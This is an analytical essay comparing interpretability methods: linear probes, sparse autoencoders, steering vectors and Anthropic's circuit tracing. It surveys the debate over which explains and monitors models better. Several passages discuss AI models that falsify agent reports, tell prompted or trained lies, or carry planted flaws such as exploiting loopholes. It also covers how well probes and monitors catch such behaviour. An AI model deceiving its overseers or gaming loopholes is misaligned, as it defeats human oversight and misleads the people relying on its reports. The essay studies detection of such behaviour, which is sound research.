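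Even a detector with a high AUROC can be hard to use. Suppose one step in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of deceptive steps with 1% false alarms. Out of 100,000 steps, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Gemini produced those runs, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected deception in the text, as a careful human reader might, rather than detecting Gemini's intentions.

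### Sparse autoencoders and the DeepMind decision

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x*:

*z = σ(W x + b)*

*x′ = D z + d*

Here *W*, *b*, *D* and *d* are learned, and *σ* sets entries to zero if they are too small. Training minimises

*‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)*

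The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards using few features. In the pentagon example, researchers would use an autoencoder with five features to try to recover the five arrows from the network's two numbers. Each column of *D* is a direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, but estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

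Google DeepMind gave its work on autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, citing a test in which a simple baseline beat them at detecting harmful intent. AxBench supports that result, since it found that linear probes detected concepts far better than autoencoders did.

That weakness depended partly on how researchers chose the features. In AxBench, selecting a feature with labelled examples raised the detection score to 0.917 without improving steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and checked how strongly each feature affected the output. Their features steered a Gemma model almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompts.

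If someone already knows which concept to look for and has examples of it, a probe is the obvious choice. Sparse autoencoders are more attractive for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and comparisons on known concepts cannot measure how well they do that. DeepMind's decision was a sensible response to results on one tool, but it gives no reason to think representations explain models better than circuits do. The winning baseline only classified messages and didn't explain what the model would do with them.

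### Anthropic's circuit tracing

The main evidence in Amodei's essay was Anthropic's new work on circuits made of features. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers also used circuits to study how models plan rhymes before writing a line of poetry and how they share concepts across languages.

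These results are relevant to whether representations explain more than circuits. A reading vector for Texas could show that the model represents the state while answering, but not that this representation leads to the answer "Austin". The circuit shows that link, though its parts are also representations.

The interventions were less tidy than the diagram. To make the model treat the place as China instead of Texas, the researchers multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. One commenter in the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE* praised the original paper for not overclaiming, but objected that removing Texas should mean multiplying by zero, and took the numbers as a sign that the autoencoder hadn't separated the features cleanly. Steering vectors raise a similar worry when researchers have to apply them at unnatural strengths.

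Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This was a more practical test than tracing one answer, but the tools were only part of each investigation. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which methods that look inside a model did not improve an AI agent's audits.

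Amodei concedes that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expects a model to contain millions. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei runs the company and says it hopes to gain a commercial advantage from the work, so this optimism deserves as much caution as Hendrycks's pessimism.

### The claim that mechanistic research has delivered almost nothing

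In the AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Besides the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders, they list three older disappointments. Images designed to show what a neuron responds to are often hard to interpret. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset, but the pattern did not hold on another.

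These are real failures, though saliency maps are a weak example because they don't try to reverse-engineer a network's computation. The BERT case is a good objection to interpreting a neuron from one dataset. It also closely resembles what happened to the honesty direction, which seemed to track truth until someone tested it on cases where the truthful answer was not the obedient one. If such failures count against mechanistic interpretability, they should count against representation engineering too.

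The essay's case is stronger on practical tools. Probes already work as monitors on large models and take little compute, while circuit tracing has no comparable use yet. But the best probes don't clearly belong to one side of the dispute. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted one of their designs from Goodfire, a company that works on mechanistic interpretability, and their results depended more on a large and varied dataset than on any procedure introduced in 2023.

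Hendrycks and Hiscott also turn Amodei's call for an "MRI for AI" against him, replying that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active without tracing thoughts from neuron to neuron. This is a fair description of what probes do. But a doctor who sees an abnormal scan usually wants to know the cause, and so would a developer whose probe indicates a lie.

Nobody in this exchange gives figures for how much money or time each programme has received, so the claim about returns on investment is hard to check. The evidence favours probes for catching bad behaviour now. Circuit tracing has done more to explain how a model reached an answer, though only in a few cases.

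### Do both programmes depend on straight directions?

Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders both assume that concepts are directions, so both could fail for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. If a concept isn't a direction, a researcher won't find it by averaging contrast pairs, and an autoencoder may split it into fragments. A circuit built from those fragments could then be misleading.

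However, needing several directions is different from being nonlinear. If the days of the week are placed around a circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same score along the Monday axis, which is the cosine of the angle. A second axis, which gives the sine, distinguishes them. Two ordinary directions are enough to identify every day, even though moving in a straight line from one day to another leaves the circle. Reading such a concept needs only more directions, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering it well requires following the curve.

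Deception may partly be another such case, since different probes work for different lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found some benefit from nonlinear methods. When they monitored agents running on Kimi K3, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, nonlinear probes on the same activations had 0.94, and two designs that combined information across layers and tokens had 0.98. On the other large models, all four designs were within 0.05 of one another. Linear methods therefore seem to miss something on some models, though not always much.

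Someone who only needs a detector can respond to this weakness by using a more flexible probe. But one of the designs that did well on Kimi K3 is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, so it gives researchers no single vector to steer with and little explanation of what it detects. A failure of linear features would hurt circuit researchers more, because they need parts that people can understand.

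### What bears on complex-systems theory?

Few of these results test complex-systems theory, and those that do point in different directions.

| Result | Directions are useful tools | Representations explain better than circuits | Complex-systems theory is a good guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes detect known concepts better than autoencoders | For | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Prompts steer better than fixed vectors | Against | Little bearing | Little bearing |
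| Steering backfires on some inputs | Against | Weakly against | Mixed |
| Circuits reveal intermediate steps | Little bearing | Against | Weakly against |
| Lie detectors improve as models do | For | Little bearing | Weakly for |

A probe beating a sparse autoencoder is little evidence about whether neural networks are complex systems, because both methods find directions in the same activations and the probe has the advantage of labels. Someone who thought of neural networks as simple machines could have predicted the same result.

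Steering that backfires is more relevant, since the complex-systems premises already gave some reason to distrust a fixed vector. The failures fit the theory's description of networks better than they fit the method people used the theory to defend. But the biases towards A or B also suggest a more ordinary cause, that some vectors captured the wrong thing.

The best evidence for the theory as a guide to research may be how well the tools work as models improve. If top-down methods suit complex systems, they should keep working as models grow, while circuit analysis should become harder. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that lie detectors worked better on more capable ones, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A judge that read only the models' reasoning and answers improved too, so the trend may only show that more capable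 models' lies are easier to tell from honest answers. The lies were all prompted, and given the drop in performance on models trained to lie, the trend may not hold for every kind of lie. A fair test would also need to measure how the accuracy of circuit tracing, and the resources it needs, change over the same range of models.
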